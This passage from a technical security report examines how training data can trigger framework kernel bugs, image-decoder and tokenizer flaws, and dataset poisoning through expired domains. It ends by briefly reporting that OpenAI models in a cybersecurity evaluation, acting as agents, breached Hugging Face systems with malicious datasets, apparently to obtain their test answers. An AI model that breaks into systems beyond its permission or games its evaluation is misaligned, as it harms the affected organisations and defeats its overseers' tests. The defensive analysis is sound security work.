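Two bugs in `StringNGrams` also came from bad attribute values, although the operation looks more exposed because it processes text. It joins neighbouring pieces of text into short sequences called n-grams and can add padding at either end. In CVE-2022-21733, TensorFlow failed to check the padding width, calculated a negative n-gram width from it and used that number to reserve memory. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3145* (2026) reproduces a demonstration in which the text is an ordinary string of six digits. OSV's *CVE-2021-37646* (2021) describes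 an earlier bug, in which the operation treated a signed n-gram width as an unsigned number. A 64-bit value of −1 read that way becomes about 18 quintillion, far more bytes than any machine can reserve.

CVE-2023-33976 is a bug in TensorFlow's `upper_bound` operation, which finds where values would fit in sorted lists. The operation crashed on arrays without exactly two dimensions, according to GCVE's *GHSA-GJH7-XX4R-X345* (2024). Most programs reach it through TensorFlow's `searchsorted` function, which first reshapes its arguments to two dimensions. A longer or more unusual training example changes the size of those dimensions but not their number. In an assessment included in MITRE's *CVE-2023-33976*, CISA recorded no exploitation and judged the technical impact to be partial.

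The `ScatterNd` operation writes values into an array at positions listed in another array. In CVE-2022-35939, the code did not check those positions. GCVE's *GHSA-FFJM-4QWC-7CMF* (2022) warns that a position that is negative or too large could put a value in the wrong place or crash the program. Positions often come from data, as when a model that arranges laser-scan points on a grid uses each point's coordinates to decide where to write. However, the flaw is in TensorFlow Lite, a version for phones and other small devices. A training cluster normally runs the full version of TensorFlow, which has separate code for this operation. A bad training example would therefore matter mainly where the cluster's operator also tests a model converted to TensorFlow Lite on the same data.

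Of the seven, only the PNG bug can be triggered by a bad file alone in a pipeline that decodes images. OSV's *CVE-2022-23585* (2022) explains that TensorFlow reserved memory when it began decoding an image and had to call a cleanup function to release it. Several error paths ended the decoding function before the cleanup, so an invalid image could leak memory, though without overwriting any data. If a job stops at its first broken image, the operating system recovers the memory when the process exits. The leak matters when a long-running ingestion worker, the process that downloads and parses outside data, skips broken files and keeps running. If each image leaked one megabyte, an attacker would need about 64,000 of them to fill 64 GB.

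OpenCVE's *CVE-2022-23585* reports that a proof of concept exists but that attackers cannot readily automate the attack. The automation assessment is about repeating an attack across many targets, so it has little bearing on a customer who can upload thousands of broken images to one service.

The last bug, CVE-2021-41220, is in a collective operation, which combines arrays from several workers, for instance to add up their gradients. GCVE's *GHSA-GPFH-JVF9-7WG5* (2021) reproduces a demonstration with malformed values for the group size and the keys that identify the group. While handling an error, TensorFlow used an object it had already handed over to another part of the program. Although the malformed arguments are inputs rather than attributes, the distributed-training software supplies them. Training examples affect the gradients that the workers exchange, but not which workers belong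 to the group.

GitHub's severity scores don't help identify the bugs that data can trigger. The PNG leak scores 4.3, with the same severity factors as the thread-count and padding-width bugs, which both require control over settings. The collective bug scores highest, although no training example can trigger it. The `ScatterNd` flaw has a score of 7.0 when calculated from GitHub's factors, but 9.8 on GitLab. GitLab also lists version 2.10 as affected, although NVD's *CVE-2022-35939 Detail* lists 2.10.0 as the release with the fix.

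### A token ID past the end of the embedding table

Language models look up each token in an embedding table, which stores one row of numbers for each vocabulary entry. If a table has 32,000 rows of 4,096 two-byte values, each row occupies 8,192 bytes and the whole table occupies 262,144,000 bytes. Valid token IDs run from 0 to 31,999, and the kernel calculates a row's byte offset by multiplying the ID by 8,192.

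Suppose a training file contains the ID 40,000. Multiplying it by 8,192 gives 327,680,000, a position 65,536,000 bytes past the end of the table. Without a bounds check, the kernel would read the 8,192 bytes at that position, which might belong to another layer's weights, and treat them as the token's row. If the process has no memory at that address, it would crash.

A missing check would be more dangerous later in the same training step. After the model makes its predictions, the framework computes a gradient for each row it used and adds it to an array the same size as the table. An unchecked ID could then cause a write past the end of that array. The attacker could choose the row through the ID, but would have much less control over the values written, because the gradients depend on the model's weights and the rest of the batch.

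Raw text cannot produce the ID 40,000 in this setup because the tokenizer only outputs IDs from its own vocabulary. It splits unfamiliar words into smaller pieces or replaces them with a token for unknown text, all of which have IDs in that vocabulary. This protection fails if the tokenizer and the table do not match. For example, if a developer adds tokens to the vocabulary without enlarging the table, text containing the first new token produces the ID 32,000, which is one past the table's last row. A customer who supplies the tokenizer files can also assign any ID to a piece of text.

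A pre-tokenized shard bypasses the tokenizer, and the training program usually reads its IDs straight into a tensor. Whoever writes the file can therefore include any IDs, even ones outside the model's vocabulary. An ordinary-looking dataset can also contain such IDs. TRL, Hugging Face's library for fine-tuning language models, skips tokenization if the dataset already has a column named `input_ids`. A service that builds on such a library and accepts tables with arbitrary columns may therefore unintentionally let customers choose token IDs.

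The shard's number format limits how far outside the table an ID can point. Many pipelines store IDs as unsigned two-byte numbers when the vocabulary is small enough. IDs then cannot be negative, and the largest possible ID is 65,535, whose row would start 274,718,720 bytes past the end of this table. Signed four-byte numbers allow negative IDs, which point to memory before the table, and IDs above two billion, which point terabytes past it.

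PyTorch checks for out-of-range IDs on both CPUs and Nvidia GPUs. On a CPU, it compares each ID with the number of rows before copying anything and raises an ordinary Python error if the ID is out of range. The program can catch the error, discard the example and continue. On an Nvidia GPU, the comparison is an assertion inside the kernel. If the assertion fails, the kernel stops and the process can't use the GPU again until the process restarts. Because the GPU works asynchronously, the error may surface several calls later and appear to come from an unrelated line.

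TensorFlow's lookup also raises an error for an out-of-range ID on a CPU, but on a GPU it returns zeros and training continues, so the operator may never notice. Nvidia's Megatron-LM, a library for training large models, can hide the mistake in a similar way when it splits the table between GPUs. Each GPU returns zeros for IDs outside its own slice, so an ID outside every slice gets zeros from all of them.

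These checks prevent memory corruption in the standard lookup, though one bad number can still end a PyTorch job. If the scheduler restarts the job from its last checkpoint and the job reads the same batch again, it will fail at the same place. Some teams write custom kernels to speed up this step, and those have only the checks the programmer included.

An operator can catch out-of-range token IDs by checking the smallest and largest ID in each shard when it arrives. The check must use the number of rows in the model's embedding table, since the tokenizer's vocabulary may be a different size. Training labels also need a check, because the loss function uses each label to pick one of the model's 32,000 scores. PyTorch conventionally uses the label −100 to mark positions to ignore, so the label check should allow −100 and the input ID check should reject it.

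### Operations whose sizes and indices come from data

In several operations, including embedding lookup and connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss, data determines a memory position or a loop length. Developers use CTC loss to train speech recognition models when they know the words in a recording but not when each one occurs. The function takes the transcript's labels and the length of each recording and transcript. For a transcript of 100 symbols, it considers 201 states at each time step because it allows a blank before, between and after the symbols. A recording with 1,000 steps therefore needs a working table of 201,000 entries. If the stated transcript length is 200 but the file contains only 100 labels, a kernel that doesn't check this would read past the end of the labels.

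Ragged tensors store rows of different lengths in one continuous array, plus a list of boundaries. Three sentences of four, zero and seven tokens have the boundaries 0, 4, 4 and 11. If the last boundary is 20 instead of 11, a kernel that relies on it will read nine tokens too many. Empty rows are also worth testing, since code that looks for a row's first or last element may not check whether the row has any.

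Sparse tensors store their nonzero values, the coordinates of each value, and the overall shape. A coordinate in row five of a three-row tensor is out of range and has the same effect as the ID 40,000 in the embedding table. Gather operations read from positions that the data may supply, and scatter operations write to such positions, so a missing bounds check is usually more serious in a scatter operation.

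N-gram operations also belong on this list, even though two bugs in `StringNGrams` depended on settings. The operation takes a list of row boundaries as an input. In CVE-2020-15205, TensorFlow did not validate that list, so bad boundaries could make the operation read beyond its own memory and return the contents. TensorFlow's advisory warned that the leaked bytes could include return addresses, which help an attacker work out where code sits in memory.

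For all of these operations, how much an attacker controls depends largely on whether the operator's own code calculates the sizes and positions. If a pipeline receives sentences and counts the words itself, the boundaries will match the text unless the counting code has a bug. But some training files contain the boundaries, coordinates or lengths. TensorFlow, for example, can read the row boundaries of a ragged tensor and the coordinates of a sparse one from fields in each stored example. Whoever writes such a file can set those fields to values that don't match the data.

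An operator can search a model for these operations and then trace where each index comes from. In the horoscope job described earlier, the text affects the token IDs, the labels and the width of each batch. The job uses no CTC loss, ragged tensors or sparse tensors. The operator of a speech service or a recommendation system would have more to check.

### PyTorch's 2025 records on data-dependent functions

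VulDB's 2025 records for PyTorch list vulnerabilities in several functions of this kind. CVE-2025-3730 concerns a denial of service in `ctc_loss`. CVE-2025-2998 and CVE-2025-2999 concern memory corruption in `pad_packed_sequence` and `unpack_sequence`, which convert compact batches of variable-length sequences back into ordinary tensors.

The two sequence functions are harder to reach through data than their purpose suggests. They take a packed object that contains the data and a count of the sequences still running at each step. PyTorch normally calculates these counts when it packs the batch, and its documentation says programmers should never create the object by hand. A programmer who does so anyway can make the counts inconsistent with the data. An attacker who supplies only recordings or sentences can change the sequence lengths, but PyTorch still calculates the counts.

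CTC loss is a more plausible route because a speech pipeline may take transcripts and lengths from a dataset. As with TensorFlow's bugs, whether the data can trigger the flaw depends on which argument is at fault and whether the pipeline calculates that argument itself. The record for CVE-2025-3730, the `ctc_loss` bug, includes the note mentioned earlier that the flaw's existence is in doubt, with a citation to PyTorch's warning about unknown models. That objection is reasonable for CVE-2025-2953, a max-pooling bug with the same note, because a model's developer normally chooses the pooling settings. It does not settle the matter for `ctc_loss`, because operators can train their own models on a stranger's data. The record also lists a patch, so the doubt seems to be about whether the bug counts as a vulnerability, not whether it exists.

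CVE-2025-55560 involves sparse tensors but probably not hostile data. The denial of service occurs when a model converts a tensor to sparse form and back and runs through PyTorch's compiler, both of which are the model developer's choices. Unless the crash also depends on particular values, an operator would encounter it during normal testing, before an attacker sent anything.

### Research on attacks through inputs

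Researchers raised the possibility of attacks through inputs before TensorFlow had its long list of CVE records. In *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017) disclosed vulnerabilities in Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, the predecessor of PyTorch. They studied the effect on common applications such as voice recognition and image classification, and reported that an attacker could crash or hang an application, or redirect its execution to compromise the system or change what the application recognised.

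Xiao and colleagues attributed the danger to the frameworks' complexity and their heavy dependence on other open-source packages. The PNG bug fits that explanation, because the attacker's file reaches native code before the model receives a tensor. The work is old enough that the individual bugs it describes are weak evidence about current software, and it focuses more on applications that use models than on pipelines that train them. But training jobs also have to decode images and recordings, often with the same software.

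More recent studies focus on finding bugs efficiently. *Your Fix Is My Exploit* describes API-level fuzzers, which generate a program for each function in a framework and then vary it. These fuzzers choose settings and data together, so a crash can come from either. *The Seeds of the FUTURE Sprout from History* (2024) extends API-level fuzzing to newly introduced libraries, which required adapting three existing fuzzers. It lists CVE records by symptom and vulnerable function, so readers have to work out who supplied the faulty argument.

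Model-level fuzzers come closer to real use because they combine operations into complete models. But *May the Feedback Be with You!* explains that they generate both the model and its input tensors. They can find bugs that arise only from combinations of operations, including combinations no ordinary developer would write. The method is well suited to improving a framework, but the tester controls far more than a customer of a data-only service does.

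Lai and colleagues used the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard list of software weaknesses, and concluded that vulnerabilities in deep-learning systems are harder to detect and fix than the list would suggest. Its categories describe the programming mistake, so the `ScatterNd` flaw is an out-of-bounds write whether the positions come from a developer's constant or a stranger's file.

To test whether kernel bugs can be exploited through training data, researchers would keep an ordinary model and its training code fixed and vary only the files that an outsider can write. They would test raw text, media and pre-tokenized shards separately, since each reaches different code. They could then sort the crashes by cause and try to turn the worst into working attacks. Without such tests, an operator cannot say what share of the published kernel bugs can be triggered by training data.

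### From a crash to code execution

Failed CHECKs and null-pointer errors normally only crash the process. When memory runs out, the operating system refuses further memory requests or kills the process. An operator can lose a training run to these bugs, but they do not run the attacker's code.

An out-of-bounds read can reveal secrets if the attacker can see the result. A prediction service may return the leaked bytes directly, as a program using the vulnerable `StringNGrams` could have done. A training service typically returns only loss figures and a finished model. Out-of-bounds data that entered the calculation would affect both, but recovering a password from those effects would be difficult.

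Bugs that write to the wrong place or reuse freed memory come closest to code execution. The attacker must still get something useful into that place, such as the address of a function the program will call later, and control enough of the written value to redirect the call. Operating systems make this harder by loading programs at unpredictable addresses and blocking the execution of memory that holds data. An attacker therefore often needs one bug to leak an address and another to overwrite memory, and must then build the attack from code already in the process.

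A GPU kernel that writes past the end of a tensor will usually damage other data on the GPU, such as weights or intermediate results. That may ruin the model without giving the attacker control over the program on the CPU. A similar bug is more dangerous in code that decodes images, builds batches or runs kernels on the CPU, because that code shares memory with the program.

People who classify the same bug can disagree about whether it could lead to code execution. Arch Linux's *CVE-2021-41220 log* labels the collective-operation bug "Arbitrary code execution", while GitHub's advisory mentions only crashes, memory-allocation errors and leaks. A use-after-free can sometimes lead to code execution, so the label is a reasonable worst case, but it isn't evidence that anyone has written an exploit.

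Someone who supplies a whole graph has a better chance of exploiting a kernel bug than someone who supplies only examples. The graph's author can choose operations that reserve and release memory in a convenient order before triggering the bug. A customer who supplies only data can't choose that order because the operator's code fixes it, and shuffling or batching may change which examples arrive together. The customer also gets little feedback, perhaps only a message that the job failed.

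Automatic restarts give the attacker more attempts. A newly started process normally receives new memory addresses, so earlier guesses are of little use. But if an ingestion service replaces crashed workers by having a running parent process copy itself, each new worker inherits the parent's addresses, and the attacker can keep guessing against the same layout. Setting aside a file after it has crashed a worker once or twice limits those attempts and keeps the file for investigation.

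## Image decoders, tokenizer parsers and the libwebp flaw

An ingestion worker for an image model may open hundreds of millions of files from websites its operator has never visited. Each file passes through a decoder, the code that turns compressed bytes into pixels. Anyone who can change a file on one of those sites can choose what the decoder reads, and for many public datasets this includes anyone who buys a lapsed domain that the dataset links to.

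### Datasets published as lists of web addresses

Many large image datasets are published as tables of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) attributes this practice to storage costs, privacy concerns and copyright. One such dataset, LAION-5B, lists five billion images that would take up several hundred terabytes. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes the same arrangement for CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs whose curators supply a script to crawl the listed addresses.

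The table stays the same after publication, but the files at the addresses can change. If a domain's owner stops paying for it, anyone can register the name and decide what its server returns. Carlini and colleagues call the resulting attack split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and a later user receive different files from the same address. The attacker cannot edit the captions or add addresses to the table, but does not need to do either to attack a decoder.

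The researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. They then checked which expired names a registrar offered for sale and calculated how much of each dataset an attacker could control for $1,000. The table gives their results for five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | Share on expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
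|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.1 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | at least 7 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |

For $60 a year, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of any of the ten datasets, or about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. New datasets are exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so on the day it was released, 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that could be bought for less than $1,000 in total.

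These percentages matter for poisoning, which takes many images. In one simulated attack on LAION-400M, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images and changed how the trained model classified a chosen picture in 60% of cases. An attack on a decoder might need only one image to reach a vulnerable copy of the software, so one cheap domain could be enough. The domain's owner also sees each visitor's IP address and user agent, so an attacker could send the harmful file only to dataset downloaders and a normal picture to everyone else.

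To check whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains for each one and logged the requests, returning only "not found" errors. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's addresses on the domains they had bought and made few unrelated requests. By that measure, an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. About 77% of the traffic carried the user-agent string built into img2dataset, the most popular downloading tool, so a flaw in its image decoder would expose most of these users.

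Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already carried out such an attack, by searching for domains whose owner and images had both changed since a dataset's release. They found one in CC-3M, where the new owner returned advertisements, and none in LAION-400M. However, they were looking for poisoning, and in CC-3M they examined only domains with more than ten images, so the search could have missed an attacker who needed to deliver only a single file.

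Other datasets distribute the content itself as periodic snapshots. Wikipedia does this on a fixed schedule, so an attacker can edit a page shortly before the snapshot, which will keep the edit even if a moderator soon removes it from the live page. Carlini and colleagues estimate that well-timed edits could get into the snapshot for 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. These edits add text, so they can reach a text parser and the tokenizer but not an image decoder.

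### Whether downloaders check hashes

Carlini and colleagues propose that maintainers publish a cryptographic hash of every image, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes. A downloader can then discard any file whose hash does not match. Because the hash is computed from the raw bytes, the downloader can check it before a decoder opens the file, which protects the machine as well as the model. The check does not help if the file was already malicious when the maintainer indexed it.

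Hash checks also remove many harmless images. Of CC-3M's 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Websites often resize or recompress images, which changes the hash. Requiring exact matches would keep only a third of the dataset. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small visual changes, would keep more, but an attacker can craft an image to match it. Software also has to decode an image to compute its perceptual hash, so this method doesn't protect the decoder.

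Six of the affected datasets now include SHA-256 hashes, and the researchers added a verification option to img2dataset. Adoption beyond that looks patchy. Three datasets that appeared after the paper's first version, including Falcon RefinedWeb, came without hashes. According to its page on PyPI, Python's package index, img2dataset calculates a SHA-256 hash of each download by default but checks it only if the user asks. The page recommends verification to people who want to be "extra safe".

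*Theia* (2026) needed 100,000 images from Incidents1M, a dataset published as a list of image addresses with labels. Its downloader saves each image under a temporary name and renames it only once the file is complete. This keeps out partial downloads and error pages that servers send instead of images, but a malicious image that downloaded completely would presumably pass.

### How the libwebp flaw worked

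In September 2023, Google released an urgent Chrome update to fix CVE-2023-4863, a flaw it said attackers were already exploiting. Cloudflare's *Uncovering the Hidden WebP vulnerability* (2023) explains that the flaw was in libwebp, the library that almost every application uses to read WebP images, although Google's announcement had described it as a Chrome bug.

WebP's lossless mode uses Huffman coding, which represents common values with short sequences of bits and rare values with longer ones. Each file describes its own code, and libwebp builds lookup tables from that description to decode quickly. Vulnerable versions reserved memory for the tables according to a fixed list of sizes, then wrote the tables into it before they had finished checking that the code was valid. A crafted invalid description could therefore make the library write past the end of the reserved memory before it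 rejected the file.

*The WebP 0day*, a technical analysis Isosceles published shortly after the update, reports that the flaw allows writes up to 400 bytes past the end of the buffer. The attacker only partly controls the values written, but Isosceles judged the flaw exploitable. The corrected version calculates the tables' size before writing anything and rejects invalid table descriptions at that stage.

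The public records disagree about the cause. NVD's *CVE-2023-5129*, a duplicate record that its issuer later withdrew, says the fixed buffer sizes did not allow for the second level of tables. Isosceles reproduced the sizes and found no valid code that needed more space, which suggests that the mistake was to write tables from an invalid code. This matters when reviewing similar decoders, because correct buffer sizes would not have prevented the overflow.

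Apple's security team reported the flaw to Google on September 6. The next day, Apple fixed two flaws that the research group Citizen Lab had discovered in an attack on the iPhone of someone at a Washington civil-society organisation. That attack, known as BLASTPASS, installed the spyware Pegasus without any action by the victim. Isosceles thinks BLASTPASS probably used the libwebp flaw, because of the timing and because Apple had recently added WebP support.

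iMessage normally opens attachments in a sandbox. The BLASTPASS attackers appear to have avoided it by placing the image inside another kind of attachment, which a different process decoded outside the sandbox. A training pipeline can have the same gap. Its operator may isolate the main decoder but forget that a thumbnail generator, a duplicate finder or a captioning script opens the same files elsewhere.

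Google had tested libwebp's lossless code with fuzzers for years without finding the bug. Isosceles explains that to trigger it, a file must contain several valid tables of the largest possible size, followed by one that is invalid in a particular way. If a single bit is wrong, the decoder stops safely. After the flaw became public, Google wrote a fuzzer for the Huffman code, but Isosceles ran it briefly and still did not find the bug. Years of fuzzing that finds no bugs is therefore weak evidence that a complex decoder is safe.

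### Copies of libwebp in training software

Updating Chrome did not fix Python programs that had their own copies of libwebp. Pillow, a widely used Python image library, includes a compiled copy in its wheels, the ready-built packages that most people install. OSV's *PYSEC-2023-175* (2023) lists Pillow versions before 10.0.1 as vulnerable, and OSV's *PYSEC-2023-183* (2023) lists versions before 4.8.1.78 of opencv-python, the Python package of the image library OpenCV. OSV published these records 13 and 22 days after libwebp's developers wrote the patch.

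According to its release notes, Pillow *10.0.1* updated its wheels to include libwebp 1.3.2. Because the wheels contain their own copy of libwebp, updating only the operating system's copy would have left Pillow vulnerable. A container image built in early 2023 and never rebuilt still has the old decoder, and code for producing a file that triggers the flaw has been public since September 2023.

The flaw affected many installations. Safety's *Libwebp*, an advisory from a company that sells dependency scanning, lists 59 million downloads a month for Pillow and about 20 million for the two main OpenCV packages combined. It also marks the OpenCV entries "macosx wheels only", a limit that OSV's record does not mention. Most training clusters run Linux, so their operators may have had false alarms about OpenCV. Checking which libwebp version a package contains would show whether it is affected.

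No attack on a training pipeline through libwebp appears to be public. The known exploitation was against people's browsers and probably their phones, where a spyware maker could expect a rare flaw to be highly profitable. Someone who wants to enter a laboratory's cluster has easier options, such as publishing a malicious model. Nevertheless, a training job that decoded scraped WebP files with an old version of Pillow would have run the same vulnerable code on images supplied by strangers.

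### PNG flaws in 2025 and 2026

PNG is older and simpler than WebP, but its reference library, libpng, had ten published flaws between late 2025 and March 2026. The most serious of the 2025 flaws, CVE-2025-65018, was a heap overflow that might allow code execution in some memory layouts. The table shows what a program must do to trigger several of the ten. libpng's simplified API reads a whole image in a few calls, while its low-level API gives the programmer control over each step.

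| Fixed in | Flaw | What the program must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6.51 | Heap overflow | Use the simplified API to read a 16-bit interlaced image as 8-bit |
| 1.6.52 | Read up to 1,012 bytes past an array | Use the simplified API on certain images with a colour palette and partial transparency |
| 1.6.54 | Two reads past the end of a buffer | Use the simplified API |
| 1.6.55 | Heap overflow | Ask libpng to reduce a large palette, without supplying colour frequencies |
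| 1.6.56 | Use after free | Use the low-level API |
| 1.6.56 | Read and write outside a buffer | Expand a palette with the version of the code for ARM processors |

Cosmin Truta, who announces libpng's releases, reports in *libpng 1.6.54* (2026) that the fix for CVE-2025-65018 introduced one of the January flaws. The next two releases dealt with much older mistakes. Truta describes an overflow that affected every version of the library in *libpng 1.6.55* (2026), and reports in *libpng 1.6.56* (2026) that the use-after-free also affected every version.

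Rejecting malformed files does not protect a pipeline from all of these flaws, because valid files can trigger some of them. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-25646*, the images that trigger the palette-reduction flaw are valid PNG files. *JLSEC-2026-6*, an advisory from the Julia programming language's security database, says the same about the flaw fixed in version 1.6.52.

Severity scores can also understate the risk to ingestion pipelines. The 2025 flaws score lower because somebody has to open a malicious file, but an ingestion worker automatically opens every file it downloads.

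### Code execution through a video

The clearest example of a decoder flaw allowing code execution in an AI system is in vLLM, a program that runs language models and answers users' requests. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778* describes two flaws that an attacker could combine. When vLLM received an invalid image, the Pillow image library raised an error that included a memory address, and vLLM returned the message to the sender. The address reduced the number of memory layouts the attacker had to consider from four billion to about eight. The attacker could then run code by exploiting a heap overflow in the JPEG 2000 image decoder, which vLLM reached through OpenCV and FFmpeg.

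GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) explains that an attacker could exploit a server running a model that accepts video just by sending it a link to a crafted video. A default installation required no login, and servers without a video model were unaffected. A video file is a container, and the compressed pictures inside it can require any of FFmpeg's many decoders, so a pipeline that accepts video accepts more than one format.

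Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the flaw critical because it lets a stranger take full control of the server without any action by a user. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) includes an assessment from February 3, the day after publication, that lists no known exploitation. vLLM fixed the problem in version 0.14.1.

vLLM serves models and does not train them, but training pipelines also load Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg. What they usually lack is the quick reply that gave away the address. A fine-tuning service could provide one by accident if it showed customers the raw error for each file it could not read. Python often identifies an object in an error message by its memory address, so an ordinary-looking log can contain the information an attacker needs. A service can avoid this by returning a fixed message, such as "image 312 could not be read", and keeping the full error for its own staff.

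### TensorFlow's list of safe formats

TensorFlow considers eight formats safe for untrusted input, based on the security history of the libraries that read them: PNG, BMP, GIF, WAV, RAW, RAW_PADDED, CSV and PROTO. Its policy tells users to sandbox the processing of everything else, including all formats opened with the add-on package tensorflow-io. The policy gives the example of an attacker who uploads a malicious video and runs code on the machine.

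The two RAW formats need almost no parsing because TensorFlow copies their bytes into a tensor as numbers. PROTO refers to protocol buffers, Google's format for structured records, which TensorFlow datasets commonly use to store examples. A well-formed record can still contain out-of-range token IDs or false row boundaries, so its contents can be unsafe even when the record is read safely.

Most of libpng's recent flaws probably do not affect TensorFlow. Its image code uses the low-level API and does not need to reduce palettes, so the likely exceptions are the two flaws from March 2026. The ARM flaw deserves closer attention because TensorFlow uses libpng to expand palettes into full colour and some newer training machines have ARM processors. Operators of such machines should check which libpng version their installed TensorFlow contains and whether it includes the affected code.

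Different programs can use different code to decode the same PNG file. OpenCV also relies on libpng, whereas Pillow has its own PNG reader. TensorFlow's assurance therefore applies only when TensorFlow itself decodes the file. Many pipelines decode images with Pillow or OpenCV and pass only the resulting arrays to TensorFlow, so TensorFlow's list is of little use to their operators.

The absence of JPEG matters most in practice. Most photographs on the web are JPEG files, so an operator who followed the policy literally would sandbox almost every pipeline that trains on web photographs. WebP is also missing, as are video formats, compressed audio formats such as MP3, and HDF5, the array format involved in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face.

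TensorFlow also uses the list to decide which decoder bugs count as vulnerabilities, so a memory error in its PNG reader can qualify but one in its JPEG reader does not. An operator who trains on photographs therefore cannot rely on TensorFlow's advisories to learn about flaws in the JPEG decoder, which handles most of the data.

### Tokenizer files

Training on text doesn't require an image decoder, but it does require a parser for the tokenizer files that usually come with a checkpoint. SentencePiece, a tokenizer library from Google, stores its vocabulary and its rules for standardising characters in a binary model file. Some of those rules are compiled, and the library looks them up by following positions stored in the file, so reading the file is more like decoding an image than reading a list of words.

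In January 2026, Google published CVE-2026-1260, a flaw in all SentencePiece versions before 0.2.1. MITRE's *CVE-2026-1260* (2026) describes an invalid memory access triggered by a model file "not created in the normal training procedure", so someone must construct or alter the file deliberately. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1909* (2026) calls it a heap overflow and scores it 8.5. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-1260*, the flaw could cause a crash, data disclosure and possibly code execution, and the affected products include Red Hat's own AI inference server.

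The severity factors class this flaw as a local attack, as they do the Transformers flaw that wrote Python files to disk, although the file's author can be anywhere. An operator who relied on Python's advisory database would have learned of the flaw late, because the database's entry for it appeared on July 7, more than five months after Google's record.

A customer who submits only text cannot exploit this flaw, because the provider chooses the tokenizer file. But the text still passes through the tokenizer's code, which can have bugs too. llama.cpp, a C++ program for running language models on ordinary computers, had both kinds of bug in 2025. In CVE-2025-49847, a malicious vocabulary in a model file could overflow a buffer as the program loaded it. In CVE-2025-52566, very long text could cause an overflow during tokenization, even with a harmless model, because the program confused signed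 and unsigned sizes. A similar bug in the tokenizer of a data-only service would let customers attack the provider's machine with text alone.

### What the defences cost

Patching is the easiest defence and would have stopped anyone who tried to exploit the libwebp flaw after its disclosure. To patch reliably, an operator has to list the native libraries inside each Python package, because a scan of the operating system's packages will miss them. But patching offers no protection while only the attacker knows about a flaw. The palette-reduction overflow was in every libpng release until its maintainers fixed it.

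Accepting fewer formats removes whole decoders from an attacker's reach. An image project could accept only JPEG and PNG, though it would lose any pictures in other formats. It has to enforce the limit by checking each file's contents, because Pillow and OpenCV choose a decoder from the first bytes, and a WebP image whose name ends in `.jpg` still goes to libwebp. In Pillow, the programmer can specify which formats to try when opening a file. For video, an operator can build FFmpeg with only the decoders the project needs, which would normally exclude JPEG 2000.

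A decoder in a memory-safe language such as Rust checks each write against the size of the buffer, so the mistake in libwebp would have caused an error or stopped the process instead of corrupting memory. The image-rs project maintains Rust decoders for PNG and WebP, but Pillow and OpenCV do not use them by default, so an operator has to change the pipeline's code. A different JPEG decoder may also produce slightly different pixels, which matters to a team that must reproduce an earlier result exactly. No memory-safe video library appears to support as many formats as FFmpeg.

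Tokenizer parsers have moved further toward memory-safe languages than image decoders. Hugging Face's `tokenizers` library is written mostly in Rust and reads a JSON file, so loading a checkpoint that includes this file often doesn't involve SentencePiece. For repositories that contain only the SentencePiece version, an operator can convert it to JSON once in an isolated process and use that file from then on.

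Decoding images in a separate process with few permissions limits the damage from undiscovered flaws. img2dataset already runs several processes, but each one downloads and resizes images, so an attacker who took over the decoder with a malicious image would also have network access. A safer design would use one process to download the files and pass their bytes to a second, which would decode them with no network connection, credentials or access to shared storage.

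The published figures for img2dataset allow a rough estimate of how much copying data to and from the decoding processes would reduce throughput. One machine processes about 1,350 images a second and reduces each to 256 by 256 pixels. At three bytes per pixel, each result occupies 196,608 bytes, so the decoding processes would return about 265 MB a second. They would also receive about 175 MB of compressed files a second. A server can copy several gigabytes a second in memory, so the copying would use a small part of one processor core. Resizing takes much more processor time, since several thousand images a second can occupy 16 cores.

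Starting a new process for every image would be too slow. If starting Python and loading the image library took a tenth of a second, processing 1,350 images a second would keep 135 cores busy with start-up alone. Replacing the process only after every 1,000 images would reduce that to about a seventh of one core, but a malicious image could then tamper with any later images handled by the same process.

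If the isolated process returns a new JPEG file, an attacker who has taken over the process can return a malicious one and attack the next decoder in the pipeline. Plain pixels in an array of known size leave much less to exploit, because the receiving program only has to check the length. That program can then compress the pixels before storing them, which reduces a million images from 197 GB to about 30 GB at img2dataset's default JPEG quality.

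After this conversion, the training job reads only files that the operator's own software wrote. img2dataset has an option that skips the conversion and saves each download exactly as it arrived. This speeds up the download, but the next program to open the files then receives the strangers' original bytes. Unless that program also runs in isolation, the first decoder to read them may run inside the training process, which holds credentials.

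## The malicious datasets that breached Hugging Face in July 2026

Between July 9 and 13, 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation got into production systems at Hugging Face by uploading datasets that its software opened automatically. The models were running as agents (programs in which a model chooses and carries out one action after another) and were apparently looking for the answers to their test.

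### What the dataset worker does

According to Hugging Face's documentation, the Hub automatically shows a preview of a dataset's rows on its page if the dataset has a supported structure and file format. To produce the preview, worker processes download the publisher's files, decode them and convert them to Parquet tables, and a public API serves the results. These workers run on Kubernetes, a system that distributes containers across a cluster of machines called nodes. Containers run on each node in small groups called pods.

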